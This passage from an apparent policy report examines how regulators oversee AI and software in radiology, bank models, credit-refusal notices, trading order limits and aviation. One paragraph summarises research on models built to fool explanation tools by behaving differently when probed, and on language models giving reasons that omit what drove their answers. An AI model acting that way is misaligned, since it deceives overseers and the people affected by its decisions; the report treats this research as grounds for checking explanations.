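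The petition was more careful than the 2021 proposal. It covered four kinds of radiology software: detection software, which marks suspicious spots; diagnostic software, which scores how suspicious a spot is; products that do both; and triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue. A company could skip the 510(k) for a new product if it already held a clearance for a related one. A triage clearance would count only towards further triage products, while a clearance for any of the other three kinds would count towards all three. The special controls would stay in force, and companies would have to monitor their products after sale, provide more information about them and sell only to sites that trained their staff. The four kinds made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices, according to *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology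 AI*.

Harrison.ai based its case on what it called an innovation gap. Carey, in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, summarised its argument that companies offer American hospitals cut-down versions of products they sell in full in Europe, because each narrow task needs its own evidence. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company described tools that check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. In the United States it held nine clearances covering 13 findings. At that rate, a tool with 100 findings would need about 70 submissions, though a company could try to put more findings into each one. Harrison.ai also pointed to a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033. A scan taken at night in a rural hospital may wait hours for a reader. The harm from delaying these tools can be as hard to see as the harm that review prevents, because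 a patient with an unnoticed tumour doesn't know that a program on sale in London would have flagged it.

Innolitics (2026), a consultancy, named AZmed, Radiobotics and Quibim among the other companies that reported narrower products in the United States than in Europe, and blamed regulation for the difference. The comparison is good evidence that the rules hold products back, but it doesn't show whether the extra findings in the European versions are accurate. Accuracy matters more as the number of findings grows. If a program checked for 100 conditions, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on a healthy scan, about 63% of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm.

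Harrison.ai counted 48 comments on the petition. Of the 20 that Innolitics classified, six were in favour, eight were in favour with conditions and six were against. RSNA opposed the petition, arguing that radiology AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or ranking a scan wrongly, and that a program's success on mammograms does not carry over to lung nodules or brain tumours. The American College of Radiology (2026) worried about who would check the software instead. Hospitals get no dedicated payment for testing AI software, and small practices would mostly have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. The public would also lose the summaries that the FDA publishes after each 510(k), which are the main public source of information on how these products perform. If the FDA did grant the petition, the College wanted other public summaries in their place and an independent national registry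 to track each product's accuracy across hospitals.

There was reason to think the FDA might agree. The administration wanted deregulation, and in February 2026 the agency had chosen Rick Abramson, a former senior executive at a Harrison.ai subsidiary, to lead the centre that directs its AI policy.

### Why the FDA refused

On 1 April 2026 the FDA denied the petition in a 16-page letter. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, described its reasoning in detail. The agency did not accept that one clearance shows a company can be trusted with its next product. The company may have little experience with the methods that produced the cleared device, and those methods may not suit another task. Testing a program that finds a spot differs from testing one that scores a spot the doctor has already identified. Each task also needs its own representative set of images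 and its own way of establishing the right answer.

The agency's most concrete evidence came from its own files. It looked at all the devices it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that reviewers had put every submission on hold, pausing the review to ask the company for more information. In each case the reasons included shortcomings in the method or results of performance testing. Many of those companies already had an authorisation for similar software, which was the qualification Harrison.ai proposed to rely on.

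Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion from this figure. If reviewers hold up every submission, including those from experienced companies, the evidence they demand may be unreasonable. (In its paraphrase, the company attributes testing problems to "most" cases, not all.) Either reading fits the number, because a hold proves only that a reviewer was dissatisfied. Knowing what happened between the hold and the clearance would settle the matter. If companies mostly explained their existing results better, the review caught little and much of the wait was waste. If they ran new tests, changed the software or dropped a claim they couldn't support, reviewers had stopped real faults. The figure also leaves out devices that never got clearance, where the most serious faults might be. Harrison.ai usefully suggested that the FDA record when companies remove findings or narrow a product's uses in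 response to its questions. Those records would help show how often the review finds a real fault and which functions patients lose because of it.

The FDA's stronger argument concerned one of the exemption factors, whether users would readily detect changes that make a device less safe. The petition stated that radiologists would. The agency answered that doctors often have to act before the true diagnosis is known. In breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a program's correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

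Suppose that a clinic screens 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, and that with the software's help doctors send 15 women for biopsy, including all five with cancer. After an update they send 20, so five more women have unnecessary biopsies. No single case looks odd, because most biopsies found no cancer before the update too. Only someone who counts biopsies and results over many patients will notice. If the update instead made the program miss one cancer, the clinic might not find out until the woman's next screening. This is why the exemption factor includes the words "before causing harm", and why a radiologist's skill doesn't satisfy it.

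The FDA gave little weight to the small number of problem reports about this software, which Harrison.ai had cited at length. According to Aguilar's *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (2026), the agency's letter explained that false positives and similar errors are not recorded as adverse events, and suggested that the FDA's own review may have kept the number of reports and recalls low. The agency also objected to the proposed monitoring after sale, because the manufacturer would have decided which risks needed action and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate the plan. It called this arrangement "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health." The FDA is also poorly placed to do this monitoring itself. According to STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026), a government audit in 2024 reported that the agency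 considered its own surveillance inadequate.

The FDA suggested that companies use change control plans to get some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai replied that the plans don't solve its main problem, and this seems right. A plan speeds up later versions of a product, but the company still has to produce evidence for each new kind of finding.

The company therefore turned to the evidence and endorsed three proposals from other people's comments. One was to accept more data from foreign hospitals, which looks like a good way to cut costs without losing much protection. The test stays the same and only the source of the images changes, and reviewers could still ask whether the foreign patients and scanners resemble American ones. Another was to count time saved by doctors as a clinical benefit.

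The remaining proposal was to rely mainly on tests of the software alone, instead of studies in which several doctors read the same scans with and without it. These reader studies are expensive, and the American College of Radiology thought they might matter less if only qualified doctors used the software. But testing the software alone cannot detect automation bias, and the mammogram experiment showed that qualifications don't remove it, even in very experienced radiologists. The FDA proposed the reader-study requirement in 2018 with the risk of false positives and false negatives in mind, so its protection against automation bias may be partly incidental. A reviewer who wanted to save money could look for cheaper ways to run reader studies before dropping them.

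### What recalls can and cannot show

Recalls offer another way to estimate the value of testing before sale. In a recall, a company corrects a product or takes it off the market, and for software the correction is often just an update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to its recall database. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. More than half of the recalls involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

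*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The raw numbers are consistent with those in the earlier study.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The gap shrinks a great deal after adjustment for other differences. In a statistical model with more than 30 variables, devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with one, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with no difference. For a typical radiology product with no reported safety problems, the model estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the ranges for the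 two estimates overlapped almost completely.

Hardware probably explains part of this. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of standalone programs. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, and some of the recalls they counted were for physical or biochemical hazards, which have little to do with algorithm validation. Both studies also relied on what companies had published about their testing. The evidence that missing validation leads to recalls is therefore suggestive but weak, and it is weaker still for the kind of standalone software that Harrison.ai wanted to exempt.

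Recalls are also a poor measure of the harm that matters most here. A program may miss more tumours without anyone noticing, and so never be recalled, while a company that looks carefully for faults may have more recalls than one that doesn't. Every device in both studies had gone through FDA review, so neither study can show what would happen without it.

The available studies show how often the FDA lets AI devices through without clinical testing. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found that companies had reported a clinical performance study for about half of the AI devices in the sample, and had stated that there was none for a quarter. The studies are limited, but they associate the absence of a clinical test with problems. That is a better argument for asking for the test more consistently than for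 abolishing the review because it is too lenient to add much.

### What the FDA did loosen

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on decision-support software, which suggests diagnoses or treatments to doctors. A 2016 law already exempts such software from FDA regulation if it does not analyse medical images and if doctors can review the basis for its suggestions themselves. The agency had nevertheless treated programs that gave a single recommendation as devices. Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Opens Comment on Rubrum Petition to Exempt Much AI from Review* (2025) quotes a report by STAT that these programs can now go on sale without review if they meet the other criteria. STAT thought the change might also allow generative AI, which produces text or images on request, for tasks such as summarising a radiologist's findings.

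The reason for the old policy applies directly to AI. The FDA's 2022 guidance warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives one specific answer than when it offers a list of options. The change is defensible because adding poor options to a list helps nobody. But the new policy relies more on the condition that doctors can review the basis for a suggestion, and doctors who can review it may not do so.

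Also in January, the FDA widened the range of low-risk wellness products that it leaves alone, such as wristbands that estimate blood pressure for people following their fitness. Mistakes in these products usually matter less, provided that nobody uses the readings to manage an illness. The agency also loosened the rules for skin cancer diagnostic aids, where mistakes can kill, by moving them down to class II from 24 April 2026, but it attached special controls, according to PRIA's *FDA Downgrades Skin Cancer Gadgets to Speed Up Doctor Tools*. As with detection software in 2020, companies got a cheaper route to market but still have to show the agency their evidence before sale.

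Generative AI fits this system badly. The 510(k) process compares a new product with a predicate, an existing product that has the same intended use, and a model that can attempt almost any task may have no obvious predicate. A company also cannot easily assemble a test set for such a model, because users can ask it questions that nobody thought to include. The FDA opened a public docket for comments before its digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative devices for mental health.

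## Independent checks, stated reasons and order limits in finance

In finance, protection comes from duties on firms rather than from a government review like the FDA's. Banks have to check their models, lenders have to tell applicants why they were refused, and brokers have to apply automated limits to orders. An American bank can start using most new lending models without asking a regulator first, and no public authority inspects a trading program before it sends its first order.

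### How banks came to check their own models

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fail together. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, attributes part of the losses to a lack of independent people to challenge those models. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded with guidance known as SR 11-7.

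The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into numerical estimates. Credit scores and machine-learning programs that estimate the chance of fraud both met this definition. The agencies wrote that a model can do harm if it is wrong or if people use a sound model for something it was not built for.

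The agencies' main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get the model changed. These people need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to make the bank act. Validators were generally to be people who had not built or used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. The agencies noted that users make poor critics because they rarely question a result that favours them and may take a model's profitable decisions as a sign that it is safe.

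Validators examined the model's design and data, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. If they found serious deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the deficiencies were fixed, and to reject the model if they couldn't be. The bank also had to review every model at least once a year, control and log changes to its code, and study the cases in which staff overrode it, since frequent overrides were a sign that the model needed work. For an AI system, these steps would address poor accuracy on unfamiliar cases, drift and bad updates.

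There is little public evidence of how well this works. Banks don't publish how many models their validators reject, so outsiders can't calculate a catch rate. The best-documented case is a failure at JPMorgan Chase, whose chief investment office adopted a new model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, in January 2012. The office had gone over its risk limit, and the new model roughly halved its reported risk. The bank's reviewers approved the model after limited back-testing, while the office pressed them to hurry. According to the bank's 2013 investigation, the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The model did not cause the office's trades, which went on to lose more than $6 billion, but it made them look safer than they were.

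A simple error still got past the bank's validation team, which suggests that the team's independence and the time it has matter more than its existence. This doesn't show that validation is waste, because the errors it catches don't become scandals.

### What changed in April 2026

Banks had long complained that examiners treated the guidance as a checklist. When OSTP asked in 2025 which rules hinder AI, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, requested a "risk-based and innovation-centric" approach to model risk (CBA, 2025). On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, while the OCC (2026) presented it as part of an effort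 to reduce "unnecessary burden".

| Point | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All banks under the Federal Reserve and the OCC, with less effort where models matter less | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones with significant model risk |
| Result of not following it | Formally non-binding, but worded as supervisory expectations | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
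| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory; simple spreadsheet sums and fixed rules are out |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result | Experts independent enough to be objective; the rigour of the review counts for more than the organisation chart |
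| Use before validation | Where a lack of data or another limitation made validation infeasible, with other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with limits on use or closer monitoring |
| Repeat checks | At least once a year | As often as the model warrants |
| Staff overrides and code changes | Detailed expectations | None in detail |
| Models bought from suppliers | Evidence from the supplier, validation and a contingency plan | Understanding, validation and monitoring; no explicit contingency plan |
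| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) contrasts the $30 billion threshold with an earlier one of $1 billion. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that only the FDIC had used the $1 billion figure. Regulators had also already begun to drop the annual check. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 bulletin under which community banks did not have to validate models every year. For a small bank with a simple, stable model, yearly validation was probably waste.

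The looser view of independence is harder to judge. The 2011 text already said that independence is not an end in itself, and it let developers do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work. The new text still warns about conflicts of interest between model builders and validators. But the agencies dropped the expectation that validators have no stake in the result, along with the advice on validators' pay and on their authority to take findings higher up. A bank can now put validators under the manager who wants the model approved and still claim that their reviews are rigorous. An outsider would have to redo part of the work to test that claim, whereas checking a reporting line takes minutes.

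The exception for urgent cases is the most worrying change. In 2011 the agencies allowed a bank to use a model before validating it if validation was not possible, usually because the bank lacked data. Under the new text, a commercial reason is enough. JPMorgan's investment office had a commercial reason in January 2012. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* does advise banks in this position to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict or monitor its use. Those are reasonable substitute controls if someone other than the manager who wants to use the model quickly decides whether they are strong enough.

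### Which failures lost a check

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance in a footnote because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning, including most credit scoring.

The 2011 definition required a numerical output, so it covered a language model that gave a number but never clearly covered a chatbot that drafts letters. Suppose a bank uses two programs to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and both estimates feed the same lending decision. One is a conventional statistical model with 40 inputs, and the other is a language model that reads bank statements and returns a percentage. After April 2026 the guidance covers only the statistical model. The footnote excludes the language model, even though it is harder to test and can fail in new ways, such as inventing a fact about the borrower.

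Agents that act on other systems also lost guidance, though the old guidance would have been less useful for them. A validator can compare a forecast with what happened, but an agent that moves money can do its damage in one action, so limits on what it may do matter more than its average accuracy.

The great majority of American banks fall below the $30 billion asset threshold, and many buy their models from suppliers. If a local employer closes and the default model at a lender with $20 billion in assets becomes less accurate, the agencies no longer generally expect anyone to compare its forecasts with the outcomes. They allow exceptions when a smaller bank uses many or complex models. The narrower definition of a model also excludes simple tools, which can fail too. In 2011 the agencies singled out spreadsheets built by users as particularly prone to model risk. JPMorgan's risk model would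 still count as a model today because it uses statistics, but a bank could exclude a spreadsheet that only did arithmetic for such a model.

The agencies can still act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Banks are still supposed to use their ordinary risk management to decide what controls to put on anything outside the guidance. The main change is in when examiners can object. Under SR 11-7, an examiner could object to a missing validation before the model had lost any money. Now the examiner has to show that the bank's practice is unsafe, which is easier after a loss. Regulators have also made it harder in general for examiners to criticize banks. In October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat asked them to reverse that because of the risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner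 Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Bankers disagree about what the footnote means. The opinion article in American Banker accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models slowed careful projects, but objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, argues that existing duties still apply and that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. The second article is right about the law, but a general duty to manage risk doesn't include SR 11-7's instruction to have someone independent try to break the model.

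### The promised questions and the examiners' framework

When the agencies published SR 26-2, the OCC said they would "in the near future" ask the public about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned. The request does not appear to have come out by early December.

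On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, issued a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", its term for AI (*Super Intelligence*, OCC 2026). The framework (OCC, 2026) is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its sixteen components include permitted uses, human oversight, testing and recovery from failures. Its main principle is that controls should get stronger as the consequences of failure get worse, however simple or sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. This is a better principle than the one in the April footnote, which sorts systems by technology.

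The framework only partly restores the lost check. It covers only banks under the OCC, and it creates no expectations for them, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. Most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do. Banks may also adapt the independence of the checks to the use, for instance when a supplier keeps updating the model. This flexibility is realistic, since a bank cannot spend three months validating a version that its supplier replaces after six weeks. The bank could still keep a fixed set of its own test cases and run them on each new version before switching.

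Other authorities are taking different approaches. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for AI examinations in September, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to agentic AI, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Three top federal regulators have also been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The federal agencies are also revising their guidance on suppliers, which affects models that banks buy, and in November they gave the public more time to comment, according to the Federal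 Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

### The duty to say why

Validation protects the bank first. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 separately protects applicants whom a model wrongly refuses. The act bans discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress added a right to know the reasons for a refusal. Supporters of that right wanted to make discrimination harder to hide and to let people correct decisions based on wrong information.

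Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A notice of denial must give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A statement that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the reasons must include it. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

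None of this mentions AI, but it severely constrains opaque models. To write the notice, a lender has to know which inputs drove the particular decision and be able to put them into words. A model that draws on thousands of raw transactions may predict defaults well and still leave the lender unable to give truthful reasons for a decision.

The duty to state reasons for refusing credit mainly exposes faults after the refusal. An applicant who reads "unpaid debt in collection" and has no such debt can dispute it. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, about one in five consumers had an error on at least one of their three credit reports that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute. The study didn't measure how many of those errors a refusal notice would have exposed, and many refused applicants surely never follow up. The duty also gives lenders a motive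 not to buy models they can't explain, though no one has measured that effect well.

### Explanations made after the decision

Lenders that use complex models often run a second program to explain each decision. Without changing the model, these post-hoc methods estimate how much each input contributed to the result. One popular family uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors.

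Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%. The estimate for a typical approved customer is 4%. A new applicant has recently changed jobs and has high card balances. The job change alone would raise the estimate from 4% to 5%, and the balances alone would raise it to 6%, but the model's estimate for the two together is 14%.

The method adds the two factors in each possible order and averages the results. The job change adds 1 point if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so it gets 4.5. The card balances add 2 if they come first and 9 if they come second, so they get 5.5. Together they account for the full 10-point gap, and the notice would list card balances first and the recent job change second. That seems fair, because both factors counted and fixing either would have got the applicant the loan.

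But the answer depends on the comparison. If the lender compares the applicant with approved customers who also have high balances, the starting point is 6%, the job change explains all 8 points, and the notice leaves out the balances. Regulation B allows some of this variation. Its commentary accepts two ways to choose reasons from an ordinary scorecard, comparing the applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants, and these can also give different reasons. So post-hoc explanations can't be rejected merely for involving a choice of comparison.

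The better objection to a complex model's stated reasons is that nobody can check them by reading the model. Anyone can add up the points on a scorecard, but a post-hoc explanation of a complex model is usually an approximation, and it can be badly wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that decided by race or sex while two of the most popular explanation tools mostly pointed to harmless inputs. This worked because the tools test a model on artificial cases, which the models were built to detect and treat differently from real ones. A lender is unlikely to do this on purpose, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of how a model decided.

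A language model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added hints towards a wrong answer to test questions. The models often followed the hints but gave step-by-step reasons that didn't mention them. Those models are old, but a lender would need evidence that its own model behaves differently before copying such reasons into a notice.

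In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, said a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that means it can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The Bureau did not ban post-hoc methods, but it expected lenders to validate the accuracy of the approximation and warned that this may be impossible for some models. That seems the right test. A lender can do a basic version by taking a sample of refused applications, changing the factor named in the notice, and running the model again. If the notice cites high card balances, for example, and lowering them barely changes the score, they were not the reason.

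Lenders can also avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that on structured data with meaningful inputs, simple models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. Where that holds, the duty is a small burden on a lender. The burden is greater where the useful information is in text or raw transactions, particularly for applicants with no credit history, whom an opaque model might have approved.

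In 2026 the right to reasons has a firmer legal basis than model validation, because it is in a statute and applicants can sue over violations themselves. The Bureau's circular was only an interpretation, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should not rely much on circulars either way. Its November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerned liability for unintentional discrimination and left the section on reasons unchanged. If lenders face less legal risk over the effects of their models, refused applicants need the notice more.

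The duty now has less supporting guidance, however. Along with SR 11-7, the OCC rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, which had an appendix on compliance. The OCC's November framework does make clear that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged and that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, according to Morrison Foerster. The duty largely fits OSTP's first assumption, that a decision's reasons can be traced to a person, except that true reasons satisfy Regulation B whoever or whatever made the decision.

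### Limits that a computer enforces

A trading error can cause large losses before anyone has time to ask for a reason. Some brokers used to let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have a price or size that looks wrong. They must work before an order reaches the market and be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The broker must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC lets each broker set its own numerical limits.

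The rule covers an order whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent chose it. The controls are hard limits if the broker builds them properly.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest American share traders, was already subject to the rule when it lost $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order of October 2013 reconstructs what happened:

1. Knight's order router took in customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. It still contained code for an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
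2. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on.
4. From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure for a second person to check, and nobody did.
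5. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to Knight staff that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". They were not designed as alerts, and people did not generally read them.
6. The market opened at 9:30. Orders that reached the eighth server with the flag set woke Power Peg, which sent child orders without end because it could no longer tell that the parent orders were full.
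7. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. The old code was still there, so those servers began to do the same thing.

In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted purchases worth about $3.5 billion and unwanted sales worth about $3.15 billion. Outside investors had to rescue the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year. The SEC fined it $12 million.

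Better change control could have prevented the error. A second person might have noticed that the eighth server had been missed, and deleting the dead code years earlier would have made the mistake harmless. Installing the software in stages did not help, because the fault could not appear until the flag was used on 1 August.

Once trading had started, only a hard limit could have worked in time. Knight had a $2 million cap on positions in the account that received the unexplained trades, but it had not connected that account to any control that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. The router also had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, which would have exposed the fault even without a dollar limit.

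### Citigroup's basket order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered the amount in the field for units instead of the field for dollar value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, described the result in their final notices of May 2024.

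Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket, about 57%. The other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, went to an algorithm to be sold in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Several share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and the regulators fined its London trading company a total of £61.6 million.

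| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended trade | Fill 212 customer orders | Sell $58 million of shares |
| Error | Old code still running on one server | Amount typed into the wrong field |
| Warnings | 97 emails that people did not generally read | 711 messages in one pop-up that the trader could dismiss |
| Hard limits | None that could stop the router | Blocked $255 billion of $444 billion |
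| Traded in error | 397 million shares | $1.4 billion of shares |
| Loss | $460 million | About $48 million |

The pop-up contained 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override it without reading the rest. Each message may have made sense to whoever added it, but a list of hundreds of lines hides the one that matters, and a trader who gets a pop-up with every large basket learns to dismiss it as a routine part of sending the order. Medicine has the same problem. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Banks' money-laundering alerts, most of which turn out to be false, raise a similar question about waste.

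Citigroup's blocks did far more than the warnings, but they caught only part of the basket, and the firm had no hard control that would have rejected all of it. A single limit on the total, at $5 billion for example, would have stopped everything and probably never interfered with the desk's ordinary work. The regulators also found that the firm was too slow to escalate alerts from its live monitoring. In the end, the selling algorithm's pace limited the damage. The algorithm sold in small portions to get better prices, so the trader could cancel more than 99% of the $189 billion. A trader in a hurry could have lost this incidental protection by choosing a faster algorithm.

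An order limit can also be too high to matter. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over erroneous orders that had disrupted the market at least 15 times. Merrill had set a limit of 5 million shares per order for one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. It had a control for each order, as the rule requires, but that control could hardly ever have blocked anything. A reviewer checking whether an order limit protects anyone should ask how high it is and how often it has rejected an order.

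### When an AI agent places the orders

Rule 15c3-5 is unusually well suited to AI agents because its limits apply however an order came about. An agent that misreads its instructions, copies another agent's mistake or gets stuck in a loop is subject to the same limit as Knight's router. The limit also works when the broker doesn't understand the agent, whereas validation and the duty to give reasons depend on that understanding.

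Order limits don't stop an agent from steadily losing money in trades that are each within the limits, or from manipulating a price with small orders. The limits also apply to each broker separately, so they won't stop a thousand customers' agents, all running on the same model, from selling the same share at once. To contain that kind of selling, American markets rely on trading halts, in a single share or the whole market, when prices move too far.

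Few new rules apply specifically to AI trading. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology with investors. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, covered AI agents in its annual oversight report in December 2025. It warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, and that their steps can be hard to trace, which makes brokers' record-keeping more important. The report creates no new duties. India's securities regulator went further in February 2025 by requiring automated orders from retail investors to carry an identifier issued by the exchange, so that investigators can tell which program sent them.

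The OCC's framework also covers banks' market activities and agents that can start transactions. A bank that applies the framework's principle of matching controls to consequences would first look at the limits on what an agent can trade and at whether the agent or its user can change them.

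## Traceable requirements and failure limits in aviation software

The market access rule works even when nobody understands the trading program, but aviation regulators have mostly relied on somebody understanding the software. An airliner can't stop in mid-air while engineers look for a fault, so its manufacturer has to show before the plane carries passengers that dangerous failures are extremely rare. For software, the manufacturer does this largely by showing that somebody can explain every line. A neural network can't meet this requirement because its behaviour comes from training data. The requirement obstructs AI, but it guards against failures that can kill hundreds of people at once.

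### Five classes of failure

In the United States, the central rule is section 25.1309 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) regulations for large airliners. It requires the manufacturer to work out how each system could fail, rate the effect of each failure, and show that worse failures are rarer. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the severity classes and the approximate probability limits for them. Engineers then give the software a level from A to E, normally based on the worst failure the software could contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet under DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software.

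| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to cope | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
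| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

A single fault, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic failure. For most systems, this ban appeared only in FAA guidance until the agency added it to the regulation in 2024.

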